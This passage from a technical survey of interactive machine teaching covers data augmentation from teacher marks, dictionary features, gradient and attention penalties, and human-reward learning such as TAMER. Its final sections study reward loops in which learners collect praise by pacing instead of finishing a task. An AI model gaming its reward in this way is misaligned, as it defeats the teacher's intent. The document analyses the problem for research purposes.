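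Augmentation can convey information that labels can't. In one of Teso and Kersting's tests, a small colored grid was positive under one rule if its four corners had the same color, and under another if the three middle squares of its top row all had different colors. Every grid in the data satisfied both rules or neither, so no number of labels could show which rule the teacher had in mind. Simulated corrections steered one type of learner, which prefers to rely on few features, toward the chosen rule, but another type hardly responded to them.

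Their most striking result comes from pictures of clothing with a small gray patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections was right 48% of the time. Adding one copy of each training picture with random content in the patch raised accuracy to 82%. Adding more copies raised it above the 85% achieved by a method that instead penalizes the network for relying on the wrong pixels.

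These corrections came from a simulated user who marked every irrelevant part that the learner relied on and never marked a relevant one. The only people in the study, 17 students, answered questions about how much they trusted a learner and made no corrections. In the grid task, the program also had the labeling rule and used it to ensure that recoloring squares never changed the label. That check isn't possible for ordinary sentences or photographs, because nobody has such a rule for them.

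CAIPI only covers parts that the learner wrongly relied on. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) extends it so that the teacher can also correct the importance of relevant parts.

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, brought this kind of augmentation to learners that play video games from the picture on the screen. In their method, EXPAND, a trainer watches a replay, judges actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter to the judgment. The program blurs everything outside the boxes, with several strengths of blur, and trains on the same judgment with each blurred picture. It also adds a penalty to the loss:

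average of |Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a)| over all actions a and all blurred copies

Here s is the original screen, f(s) is a copy with the background blurred, and Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward after taking action a. The penalty is zero only if the blurring changes none of these estimates.

Guan and colleagues chose blurring because it removes detail without adding anything new. Covering the background with black rectangles is a common alternative, but it would be risky in one of their games, where a taxi has to deliver passengers to a black square.

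They first tested EXPAND with a program in place of the trainer. In the taxi game and in Pong, the learner reached near-optimal play with about 35% fewer samples. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did no better than a learner that received the judgments without the boxes. Blurring or cropping the picture without regard to the boxes did not help and sometimes made performance worse, so the benefit came from using the boxes to choose which parts to leave unchanged, not just from having more pictures.

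In a test on a racing game, adding boxes slowed human trainers surprisingly little. They averaged 2,026 judgments in 30 minutes with boxes and 2,405 without, and the learner with boxes still played better, though each method had only three runs. The interface was the main reason marking slowed these trainers far less than those in Taneja and colleagues' experiment, where it increased the time four- to eightfold. Software outlined the cars and lanes in advance, so trainers mostly had to deselect what didn't matter, and the program applied each response to all the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier.

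### Asking what may change

A teacher has to think of a feature before marking it as irrelevant, and people find this hard. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked five people to list, without help, the features that mattered to a robot's task. None did better than chance. Two listed too many because they weren't sure what might affect the robot. The other three listed too few. Given the instruction "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they named the target's color but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the target could be anything but a pan.

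Peng and colleagues therefore have the program propose the feature. In their example, a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in the factory crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner demonstrates the task once. The program then tries altered versions of the scene, looking for the smallest change that would make the robot's own actions match the demonstration. It finds that the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug. It shows the owner the failed attempt next to the imagined success and asks whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the program copies the demonstration with every material available to it, keeping the movements the same, and trains the robot on the copies. Andi Peng told MIT News that the aim was to demonstrate with one mug instead of 30,000 (Zewe, *A faster way to teach a robot*, 2023).

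The question is necessary because the answer depends on the person. If an owner thinks of the glass object as a cup, and so didn't mean it when they said "my mug", they should answer that the material matters.

Twenty people tried this on 12 simulated tasks each. They were significantly better at finding the feature behind a failure after seeing the imagined success, especially in the environment with the most features. When the feature mattered to their assigned goal, they correctly rejected the proposed variation 79% of the time.

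They did not reject it in the remaining fifth or so of such cases, and augmentation multiplies these mistakes. One of the environments had 81 colors. If someone wants the robot to fetch only blue objects but mistakenly agrees that color is irrelevant, the program can make a wrong demonstration in each of the other 80 colors. The study doesn't measure this harm. Its training experiment covered only tasks in which the feature really was irrelevant, and it simulated answers from people's accuracy rates instead of using their actual answers. In those tasks, more accurate answers made training more efficient.

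The form of the question also limits what people can express. A user can accept every color or insist on one but, as Peng and colleagues note, cannot accept blue and green while excluding red.

### Variations written by language models

BERT fills one gap at a time, but newer language models can rewrite a whole sentence, which makes it practical to change the part that determines its label and give the new sentence a different one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) works with pairs of sentences labeled by their logical relation, such as contradiction. It prompts a language model to edit the first sentence as little as possible so that the pair fits a stated label. *CoBA* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to break a text into simple statements and rebuild it as new training examples that counter misleading correlations.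 No teacher marks anything in either method, so whether the new labels are correct depends on how well the model made the edit.

*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Mocha, a system for teachers who are still working out what their labels mean. The learner classifies text with readable rules. Suppose it has learned that a restaurant review containing "delicious" or "good" is about the product. GPT-4o then writes variations of the review "Breakfast was delicious" that still fit the rule but should have another label. For the label "price", it might use a phrase such as "good but overpriced". The teacher accepts or rejects the suggested label, and the learner trains on the answer.

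Taneja and colleagues' system adds variations of an unimportant word directly to the training set. Mocha instead asks the teacher to label its variations, which target cases where the learner's rule is probably wrong. One participant found that the learner was associating the word "sister" with the label "fearful", and got it to drop the rule by labeling generated sentences that mentioned a sister but weren't fearful.

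Eighteen people used Mocha to classify either restaurant and shop reviews or emotions in stories. Gebreegziabher and colleagues scored each learner against its own teacher's final labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the learner's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Adding the generated sentences raised the score for 16 of the 18 participants, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The other two scores fell, one slightly and one from 0.92 to 0.78. But the learners that trained on generated sentences had more labeled sentences in total, so the comparison shows that the extra labels helped, not that they helped more than the same number of labels on real sentences would have.

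*Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test of the generation method, used GPT-4o to check how cleanly the generated sentences changed labels. For reviews, 98% had taken on the intended new label, but only 45% had lost the old one. Presumably many were about two things at once, as "good but overpriced" is. Training on such a sentence as an example of "price" alone would teach the learner to ignore the praise for the food. The method filters out sentences that keep their old label, but it relies on a language model to identify them. In simulated teaching with fewer than 70 labeled examples, the whole approach performed up to twice as well as the alternatives, and its advantage shrank as more were added.

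*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to images. In one example, a classifier has to recognize blond hair but has seen few blond men, so it partly relies on whether the person looks female. The program alters a picture of a blond woman until the classifier's answer changes to "not blond". Sometimes the result is a blond man. The teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the hair color really changed. If it did, the new picture is labeled "not blond". Otherwise it keeps the label "blond". The teacher doesn't have to know in advance that the classifier has confused hair color with sex.

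Checking every picture this way limits the scale and removes part of augmentation's appeal, which was that one mark could produce many examples without further work. Bender and colleagues consider human teachers impractical for experiments that need feedback on thousands of images. As an alternative, they describe artificial teachers, such as a second model trained on data without the misleading correlation.

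Leaving the variations unchecked to save that work is risky. *Macro* (2026) compared several ways of generating altered texts as additional training data for two classification tasks. Only one improved accuracy on both tasks. Another reduced accuracy on both, by 0.8% and 2.2%, even though the experiment kept an altered text only if a model confirmed its new label.

### How augmentation misreads a teacher

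The late-work question from the Jill Watson data, "What is the penalty for submitting work past the deadline?", shows how a reasonable mark can lead to a false example. Suppose a teacher marks "penalty" and "deadline" as important, and marks "past" as unimportant because the other two words are enough to recognize the topic.

The learner now hides "past" and has BERT fill the gap in "What is the penalty for submitting work … the deadline?" Suppose the top three words are "after", "by" and "before". All three fit the gap, and the learner adds all three questions to its training set as examples of late-work policy. The version with "after" is correct, but the one with "by" makes little sense, and the one with "before" is about handing work in early, so its label is wrong.

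The teacher meant only that a reader could do without the word, but the learner treated it as replaceable, as with "How" and "When" in the question about turning in an assignment. The interface makes the two easy to confuse because the importance scores it shows come from deleting words, while the new examples come from replacing them. Replacing a word like "past" can reverse the meaning even when its score is low. BERT doesn't prevent this mistake, because it ranks words by how well they fit the gap, and opposites often fit equally well.

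The harm from the false example depends on what the learner has already learned. The system's fast model is a perceptron, which keeps a score for each combination of word and label and, in its standard form, changes the scores only after a mistake. If it already classifies the "before" question as late-work policy, the false example changes nothing. If it had correctly connected "before" with ordinary submission, the false example weakens that connection, and a student who later asks "Can I hand in my work before the deadline?" is more likely to get an answer about penalties.

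A feature can also be irrelevant in one example and decisive in another. Ma and colleagues give the style of the buildings, the color of the car and the number of people walking at the side of the road as examples of features that don't matter to a self-driving car. But the number of pedestrians is irrelevant only until one of them steps off the curb. A learner that ignores a feature everywhere because it was irrelevant in one example makes the same mistake as one that applies a spoken correction too widely. Taneja and colleagues' system largely avoids this mistake because it varies a word only in the sentence where the teacher marked it. It does store approved replacements, so "submit" will be the first suggestion the next time a teacher marks "turn", even in "When is it my turn to present?", but the teacher can reject it.

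In robotics, people may judge whether a feature matters to the goal, when the learner needs feedback on whether it matters to the movements. An owner who says that the shape of the mug is unimportant probably means that any mug will do. Peng and colleagues' program would then create copies of the demonstration in which the mug's shape changes but the movements stay the same, and a grip that suits a tall mug may fail on a wide one. Their example of reusing movements for a glass mug assumes that it has a similar size and shape.

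EXPAND has a related problem. The trainer draws boxes around whatever matters for judging one action, but the penalty requires the estimated future reward of every action to be the same with or without the rest of the screen. Suppose a character must climb down a ladder now and fetch a key later. A trainer judging the climb may box the character and the ladder but not the key. The key still affects future reward, but the penalty discourages the learner from taking it into account.

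EXPAND interprets everything outside the trainer's boxes as irrelevant, so it blurs a car that the trainer overlooked just as it blurs the scenery. In Taneja and colleagues' method, teachers mark the unimportant words, and the learner leaves unmarked words alone. This takes longer, but an oversight does less harm.

The opposite mistake is to mark something as important only because it stands out. A trainer may leave a box around a distant car because the software had already drawn it. Teso and Kersting warn that a learner's explanations can also draw a user's attention to irrelevant parts, especially early in training, when the learner's reasons can be arbitrarily bad. They suggest withholding explanations for the first few rounds. In EXPAND, an unnecessary box keeps its contents sharp in every copy, so the learner never learns that they don't matter. Marking too little as important is usually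 worse than marking too much, because it produces wrong examples rather than just missing a chance to teach.

Showing a variation beside its original can also influence the teacher. One Mocha participant labeled a generated sentence both "sad" and "fearful" because the original had been fearful, and said they would probably have chosen only "sad" without seeing the original. The learner receives the generated sentence without that context, so it may associate fear with words that don't express it.

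Some of what teachers mean doesn't belong to any one part of an example. *Talking Back* (2025) discusses a system that challenges its user when two similar items have different labels. The user might answer that a certain property is much larger in one item than in the other. A learner could split this answer into a reason for each item, but neither reason would mention the features the items share. If the learner then varied everything the user hadn't mentioned, it would change those shared features too, although the user may have left them out only because they didn't distinguish the items.

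The same difficulty arises when a label describes how two sentences relate. *iFlip* (2026) compares ways of altering such pairs and suggests that changing the words that scored as important often misses the logical relation between the sentences. A teacher also can't easily mark something that is missing. If an email is suspicious because it lacks a greeting, for example, there is no word to highlight. Bender and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that highlight parts of an image.

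## Feedback turned into features or penalties

A teacher can't highlight a greeting that an email lacks, but can give the learner a list of greeting words, such as "dear", "hello" and "hi". The learner counts how often these words appear in each email and trains on the count along with its other inputs. If suspicious emails usually have a count of zero, the learner can learn the connection without any invented examples.

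Researchers call such a list a dictionary. Jandot, Simard and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification*, turn it into an input feature with the value

F = log(1 + N)

where N is the number of places in the text that match any term on the list. One match gives 0.69 and three give 1.39, so each further match adds less. The learner treats all terms on the list alike, so what it learns from emails with "hello" also applies to emails with "hi". But a single bad term can then spoil the whole feature. A dictionary of months includes "May", which also matches "May I help you".

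Jandot and colleagues address this with a second model, which estimates from the surrounding words how likely a word in a given position is to belong to the dictionary. The feature then counts only the positions where this probability is high enough. It does not count "may" in "you may or may not have noticed", but it can count a month that the teacher forgot to list.

They tested both kinds of dictionary on web pages for two topics, health and music. For health, the classifier ranked a random health page above a random other page 86.4% of the time with plain dictionaries and 95.1% with context, compared with 93.3% for a standard model with a separate feature for every word. The order was the same for music. The standard model had slightly higher accuracy, but accuracy means little here because always answering "no" would have been right about 96% of the time. The researchers did the teaching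 themselves, and the 27 health dictionaries took 2.4 hours, including labeling pages. *ICE* (2014) describes an interface in which non-experts write and edit dictionaries while they label. According to Taneja and colleagues, participants in that study who knew machine learning did no better than the others.

### Tying words to classes

A dictionary defines what the learner counts, but the learner still needs labeled examples to learn how the count relates to the classes. A teacher can supply both by tying a word to a class. *Document Classification Through Interactive Supervision of Document and Term Labels*, by Godbole, Harpale and colleagues, uses a learner that scores a document by adding up a weight for each word, plus a constant b. Each word the teacher ties to a class is treated as a document in that class containing only that word. Training pushes every document in the class toward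 a score of at least 1, so the word's weight has to be about 1 − b or more. The teacher can also join words into a single feature, so that "blood bank" no longer counts as a "bank".

Godbole and colleagues found that word labels helped only a little in their tests, and they recommend them mainly for getting started. The labels came from a classifier trained on all the available documents, so the tests don't show which words people would choose.

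Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, uses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that compares how probable a text's words are under each class. It estimates these probabilities by counting:

P(word | class) = (m + n) / (sum of m + n over all words)

Here n is how often the word occurs in documents labeled with the class. The prior, m, is the number of imaginary occurrences the learner starts with, normally 1 for every word. When the teacher ties a word to a class, Settles raises m to 51 for that word in that class, so the teacher's input counts as much as 50 real occurrences.

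Suppose there are 1,000 possible words and no labeled documents yet, and the teacher ties "turn" to the class "submission". The word's probability in that class becomes 51/1,050, or about 0.049, compared with 0.001 in any other class. A single "turn" then multiplies the odds of "submission" over another class by about 49. Labeled documents weaken this effect only gradually. If the learner then sees 1,000 words of text from each class, a single "turn" still multiplies the odds by about nine, even though the word occurred five times in each class.

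Settles had five members of his research group teach three tasks for six minutes each. They took 3.2 seconds on average to tie a suggested word to a class and 10.8 seconds to label a document. In 13 of the 15 trials, people trained a better classifier when they could do both than when they could only label documents.

One of the two exceptions involved sorting university web pages. The user found it easiest to think of words for the class "course", which received 71% of his word labels. They included "instructor", which also suits faculty pages. Most of these labels were probably fair, but they gave the learner far more imaginary evidence for "course" than for the other classes, and it misclassified other pages as course pages.

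Every tied word also gets the same 50 occurrences, however strongly the teacher associates it with the class. A baseball fan can't tell the system that "inning" is a better sign of baseball than "score". In a simulation on news articles, tying 100 words instead of 10 reduced accuracy. The simulated teacher had run out of good words and was offering weak ones, such as "south" for articles about company acquisitions. The learner gave these the same weight as the rest.

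### Penalizing the wrong reasons

The same marks can also change what training tries to minimize. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the loss

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term, the familiar negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, rewards right answers. Here ŷₙₖ is the probability the learner gives to label k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others.

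The second term concerns the reasons for the learner's predictions. xₙⱼ is one input of example n, such as a pixel, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if the teacher marked that input as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative, also called the input gradient, measures how much the learner's log probabilities would shift if the input changed slightly. Squaring it makes shifts in either direction count. If the teacher didn't mark an input, Aₙⱼ multiplies its squared derivative by zero, so the learner can rely on that input without increasing this term.

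The third term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count.

Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on the relevant parts instead. But nobody knows how large these gradients should be, and they should be small when the learner already assigns a high probability to its answer.

Designers normally choose λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. But if the held-out data contain the same misleading cue as the training data, a learner that exploits the cue will score well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. If λ₁ is much too high, the learner ignores the labels and guesses.

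For a learner that scores an image as w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + b, the gradient of the score with respect to the irrelevant feature φ₂ is w₂, so the penalty pushes w₂ toward 0. Training on altered copies does the same, but someone has to decide what may replace the marked part. However, the penalty measures only the effect of tiny changes around each training example. Suppose a more flexible learner's output jumps when φ₂ passes 2.5 and is flat everywhere else. For examples where φ₂ is 0 or 5, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty, although the output depends entirely on φ₂. Pairing an image with a copy in which φ₂ had changed from 0 to 5 would have revealed this dependence.

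A penalty can also express more than "ignore this". In Erskine, Clifford and colleagues' *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (2024), the teacher draws an arrow from an example toward the other class. The added loss is close to 0 if the probability of the example's own class falls along the arrow, and close to 2 if it rises. The interface works with points on a plane, where it is easy to see which way to draw, but it is much harder to say what an arrow would mean for a sentence.

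### One sentence, three mechanisms

Taneja and colleagues give the example question "How do I turn in an assignment?", with the label "submission". A teacher might mark "turn" and "in" as important and the other five words as unimportant. If a student then asks, "When is it my turn to present?", how strongly will the learner associate this question with submission?

To compare the mechanisms, assume a learner that gives each word one weight and scores a sentence by adding up its words' weights. Every training sentence about submission must score at least 1, and the learner chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that meet this requirement.

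| Use of the marks | What must score at least 1 | Weight of "turn" | Weight of "assignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, label only | The sentence | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Augmentation | The sentence and 15 variations, three for each unimportant word | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Strong penalty | The sentence, with no weight on unimportant words | 0.50 | 0 |
| Feature | "turn" alone and "in" alone | 1 | 0 |

The new question shares only "turn" with the old one, so its score is essentially the weight of "turn". With the feature, the learner treats a question about giving a presentation as a clear case of submission. With augmentation, it has little more reason to do so than if the teacher had marked nothing, because each variation changes one word and leaves the others to share the credit. If the teacher also approves "give", "submit" and "put" as replacements for "turn", the weight of "turn" falls slightly,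 to 0.16, since some sentences now have to score 1 without it. The marks are the same in every case, and the designer's choice of mechanism determines how much they affect the learner's answer.

The last column shows a different misreading. The teacher probably meant that "turn in" was enough to recognize the topic. The penalty instead keeps the weight of "assignment" at zero, and because this learner has only one weight per word, that applies to every sentence. The learner then can't use the most informative word in "Has my assignment arrived?" With the feature, the weight is also zero, but only because the learner doesn't need the word yet, and later examples can still raise it.

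A neural network can better distinguish between uses of a word, for example by learning that "turn" matters when "in" follows it. Its gradients also differ from one sentence to the next, so a penalty may have little effect on sentences unlike the marked one. Jandot and colleagues' context model would probably also exclude "my turn" from a dictionary of words for submitting.

### What a penalty achieves

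Ross and colleagues tested their loss on handwritten digits with misleading gray patches like those Teso and Kersting later used on pictures of clothing. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored only 55% when the shade of the patch stopped matching the digit. Marking the patches as irrelevant restored its ordinary accuracy. The program that added the patches also marked them, so the marks were complete and exact, which a person's might not be.

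Teso and Kersting's colored grids, with their corner rule and top-row rule, also come from this study. Without feedback, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule. The switch required marks on about 1,000 grids, or only 50 if every training batch included some marked grids. With weaker penalties or fewer marks, the network often learned a mixture of the two rules.

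The switch worked because the remaining rule was the one the researchers wanted. Marking the corners doesn't direct the learner to the top row, and if the data had contained another shortcut, the network could just as well have learned that instead. Marking more of the grid is more informative. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network needed fewer than 100 grids to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

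Ross and colleagues use this switching when no teacher is available. They train a model, penalize whatever it relied on most, train another, and let an expert choose among the results. On the digits, one round was enough to overcome the gray patches, but in some cases the last models began to use them again. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the words the models relied on changed from round to round. Accuracy mostly stayed high on the training posts but was unstable on new ones. If a teacher rules out one misleading word, the learner may therefore rely on another.

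The penalty can also make a learner worse overall. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tried it on photographs of skin lesions, a task in which models can use bandages as a shortcut. Accuracy on the group of pictures the model found hardest rose from 52% to 63%, but average accuracy across groups fell from 82% to 73%. The network had become insensitive to the lesions as well as to the marked areas. Ghitu and colleagues attribute much of this to the loss's third term, a penalty on large weights. This weight penalty has to be strong to suppress the shortcut, and it doesn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant inputs.

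Their own version searches a range of variations of the marked region for the largest gradient and penalizes it. This closes the gap in the example with the jump at 2.5 if the range is wide enough. On the skin lesions, one variant reached 87% accuracy on average and 78% on the hardest group. On film reviews with an artificial shortcut, average accuracy was 50% with ordinary training, 71% with the original penalty and 87% with the best robust variant. In their tests, marking a fifth of the training examples could be enough for the robust version, whereas the original penalty quickly lost its effect as marks became scarcer.

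*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) identifies a further problem. The loss terms for right answers and right reasons can pull the learner's weights in opposite directions, and training may then settle on a poor compromise.

### Penalties on attention

Many language models use attention, a set of weights that determines how much each word contributes to an intermediate result. The weights add up to 1 and are easy to display, so they look like a ready-made explanation. A designer can add a loss term that grows as the attention weights depart from the teacher's marks.

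A teacher's marks and a model's attention weights don't match exactly. Attention weights sum to 1, so if a teacher gives four words a mark of 1, the weights on those words can average at most 0.25. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) found that training the weights directly on the marks didn't work in their models. They instead applied the penalty to the scores from which the model computes the weights.

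This made attention more like people's marks on all three of their datasets, but it didn't improve the classifier. Performance stayed about the same on restaurant reviews and on social media posts labeled for hate speech, and fell on pairs of sentences labeled by their logical relation. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall to the instructions given to the people who marked the pairs, which led them to leave out words that both sentences shared. The learner treated every unmarked word as unimportant, but shared words can be what makes one sentence follow from another.

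Nguyen and colleagues used an older type of network than the transformer. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested an attention penalty on four small transformers, with six sets of texts. The penalty could help when a model had to classify texts from a new domain, as BERT did with arguments on unfamiliar topics, but the results varied with the task and the model. Training was no more likely to improve when the marked words alone were enough to predict the label.

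### Better explanations, same behavior

Penalizing a learner's explanations rests on the assumption that improving them will also change how it makes decisions. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this assumption with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. A colored patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture was linked to the correct label in up to 95% of cases during training, but not at test time. The "teacher's" mark was the exact outline of the garment.

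They used this outline to augment the training data with images of the garment alone, to penalize gradients outside the outline, or to push the network's explanation to match it. Augmentation raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the penalties on explanations raised it by at most 1.6. However, these penalties improved the explanations most, raising the share of importance that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average. The small accuracy gains are best cases, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test without the link.

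The improvement also depended on the measure of importance. It was clearest for explanations based on gradients, which the penalties had trained directly, and weaker and less consistent for methods that hide parts of the picture and measure how the answer changes.

These gains are far smaller than those on the digits with gray patches. One likely reason is that the shade of the patch identified the digit in every training picture there. In Dembinsky and colleagues' data, at least some pictures contradicted the shortcut, so the network had already learned from the labels alone to rely on it somewhat less.

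Augmentation worked best when the shortcut could be cut away from the garment, as with the patch and often the background. A tint also covers the garment, so removing the background doesn't remove it. Penalties compared better with augmentation on tints, though their gains were still small and inconsistent.

A designer can use the same marks in both ways. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) adds altered copies of each picture, then trains on them with Ross and colleagues' penalty. Dembinsky and colleagues found that the benefits of such methods don't simply add up when the methods are combined, although they didn't tune their combination as a whole. When the colored patch was most reliable, the combination made the network more accurate, less dependent on the patch, and much more likely to highlight the garment. But the highlighted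 areas became a poorer guide to which parts of the picture affected the network's answers. The explanation had apparently shifted toward the garment more than the network's behavior had.

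## Praise and blame taken as reward

Praise and blame seem easier to turn into numbers than marked words are, because a thumbs-up can count as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. A reinforcement learner can treat these numbers as its reward and look for the policy that collects the most praise. But a teacher who praises a step usually means only that the step was right.

Suppose someone is training a virtual dog to walk along a path into a house. The teacher gives +1 for each step toward the house and −0.5 for each step back, and training ends when the dog goes through the door. On the last tile before the door, going in is worth 1, with nothing afterward. The dog could instead step back, losing 0.5, step forward again, gaining 1, and keep doing this. With a discount factor of γ, pacing back and forth forever is worth

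−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.9 this comes to about 2.1, more than twice the value of going in. The two options have equal value when γ is about 0.82. At any higher γ, a dog that maximizes reward never enters the house, even though the teacher judged every step correctly.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues study such loops in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They call a loop a positive reward cycle if the learner returns to where it started with a net gain in reward. A net gain doesn't always keep the dog outside. At γ = 0.7 the loop is worth about 0.39, so the dog still goes in. Their formal result therefore covers only loops that depart from the target behavior and are worth more than following it. A teacher whose feedback never changes and contains such a loop can't teach the target behavior to a learner that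 maximizes reward. A time limit doesn't necessarily help, because a dog that knows the limit can pace for most of the session and go in at the end.

The teacher can break the loop with a bigger reward for going in or harsher blame for stepping back. At γ = 0.9, the reward for going in would have to exceed 2.1, or the penalty for each step back would have to exceed 0.71. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 24.6 and 0.97. At γ = 1, no reward for going in is large enough, and the blame for a step back has to be at least as strong as the praise for a step forward. To choose these numbers, the teacher has to know γ and work out how praise and blame add up over many steps, even though they only wanted to convey which steps were right.

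### TAMER

A designer can also avoid the loop by setting γ to 0. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER that does this. It first works out which actions a response refers to. People need a moment to react, so TAMER spreads each response over the recent actions that could have prompted it. In one later experiment, these were the actions between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds before the key press. It then uses ordinary supervised learning to predict how much praise each action would get in each state. Finally, it picks the action with the highest prediction:

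action = the a that maximizes Ĥ(s, a)

Here Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted human reward for action a in state s. Beside the door, the prediction is 1 for going in and −0.5 for stepping back, so the dog goes in. The learner never adds up praise over time, so a loop has no advantage.

TAMER's designers call the feedback reward, but with γ set to 0, TAMER treats it as a judgment of a single action. This makes sense only if the teacher has already taken the future into account. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) states this assumption. Shah and colleagues point out that TAMER learns a bad policy if the teacher rewards only what is good at that moment and leaves the learner to work out the consequences.

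For example, a teacher might give a dog a treat only when it enters the house. TAMER learns to take the last step but has no reason to prefer any of the earlier ones. A learner with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 values the last step at 1, the one before it at 0.9 and the one before that at 0.81, so it heads for the door from anywhere on the path.

| What the teacher does | Learner with γ = 0 | Learner with γ = 0.9 |
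|---|---|---|
| Gives +1 for each step toward the house and −0.5 for each step back | Goes in | Paces outside the door |
| Rewards only going in | Learns only the last step | Goes in |

Neither setting suits both teachers. The discount factor is normally just part of the learning algorithm, but here it also determines how the learner interprets praise. At 0, the learner treats praise as a judgment of everything that will follow from the action, while at higher values it treats praise as a judgment of the moment alone and has to add the value of what follows.

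### The discounting studies

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed earlier systems that learned from human reward and were the first to report that these systems tended to use low discount factors (γ). When programmers write the reward themselves, γ is rarely below 0.9. When people supplied the reward, designers had chosen 0.7, 0.75 or 0.9, and TAMER used 0. The one apparent exception used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

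MacGlashan and colleagues mention that some of these systems succeeded in controlling a prosthetic arm or in learning how to behave in an online chat room, although the people in the chat room gave less and less feedback.

The values are probably low because people praise more than they blame. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. All but one gave more praise than blame, and the exception gave equal amounts. Some of the Tetris agents they trained could not clear ten lines in a game and still received mostly praise. When most responses are positive, some loop of actions is likely to have a positive total. With γ at 1, a learner that can repeat that loop will never finish the task. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

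Knox and Stone tested it with recorded feedback from 19 of these people, who had taught TAMER the driving task, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to build up speed. They turned each person's feedback into a fixed model of that person's praise and trained new learners on it with different values of γ. With γ at 1, all 19 models produced a learner that ended up failing to reach the top within the 400-step limit. At 0.99, 18 did. The learners often drove well at first and then got worse with more training, as they learned to collect praise without finishing. With all 19 models, learners collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

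The feedback stayed the same and only the learner's use of it changed, so this nearly meets the rough test for a misreading. But the people had been training a learner with γ at 0, and they might have taught a far-sighted one differently.

So in the next experiment, people trained learners that already used the γ under test. They pressed one key for reward and another for punishment while a simulated robot looked for water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps. The learner modeled their feedback as TAMER does, but used the model to plan ahead, updating its estimate for every square about 40 times per step. It therefore nearly always followed the best plan for collecting praise, so any failure would probably come from that goal rather than from poor planning.

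Success fell as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. Each group had only seven to ten people. Of the 42 people, 35 gave feedback containing at least one loop with a net gain.

People adapted somewhat. Everyone who trained a learner with γ at 0 gave more praise than blame, while most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more blame. One trainer noticed that only the punishment key seemed to work. In every group, the learners that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than all the others. A failing learner would normally get more blame, so this pattern suggests that the praise was causing the failures.

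Even if blame works better, converting every response to a negative number helps only when reaching the goal is the sole way to end the task. The learner then hurries to the goal to end the punishment. If the robot can also fall into a pit, and the pit is closer than the water, the fastest way to stop the punishment is to fall in. To prevent this, the designer would have to know in advance which endings are good, which is what the teacher is supposed to convey.

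### Letting the task continue

Knox and Stone found another way to use a high γ in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. When the robot reaches the water, the program moves it back to the start, and the learner treats this as an ordinary step in one endless task. The learner can then keep receiving praise after reaching the goal.

The dog example shows why this helps. Suppose going through the door takes the dog back to the start of the path. If it keeps walking toward the house, it earns +1 on every step, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Pacing outside the door is still worth only 2.1. Walking the path is worth more than pacing at every γ below 1. Adding the same amount to every reward in an endless task doesn't change which policy is best. In a task that ends, it can, because a policy that takes longer collects the extra amount more often. A generally positive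 teacher therefore does less harm if the task doesn't end.

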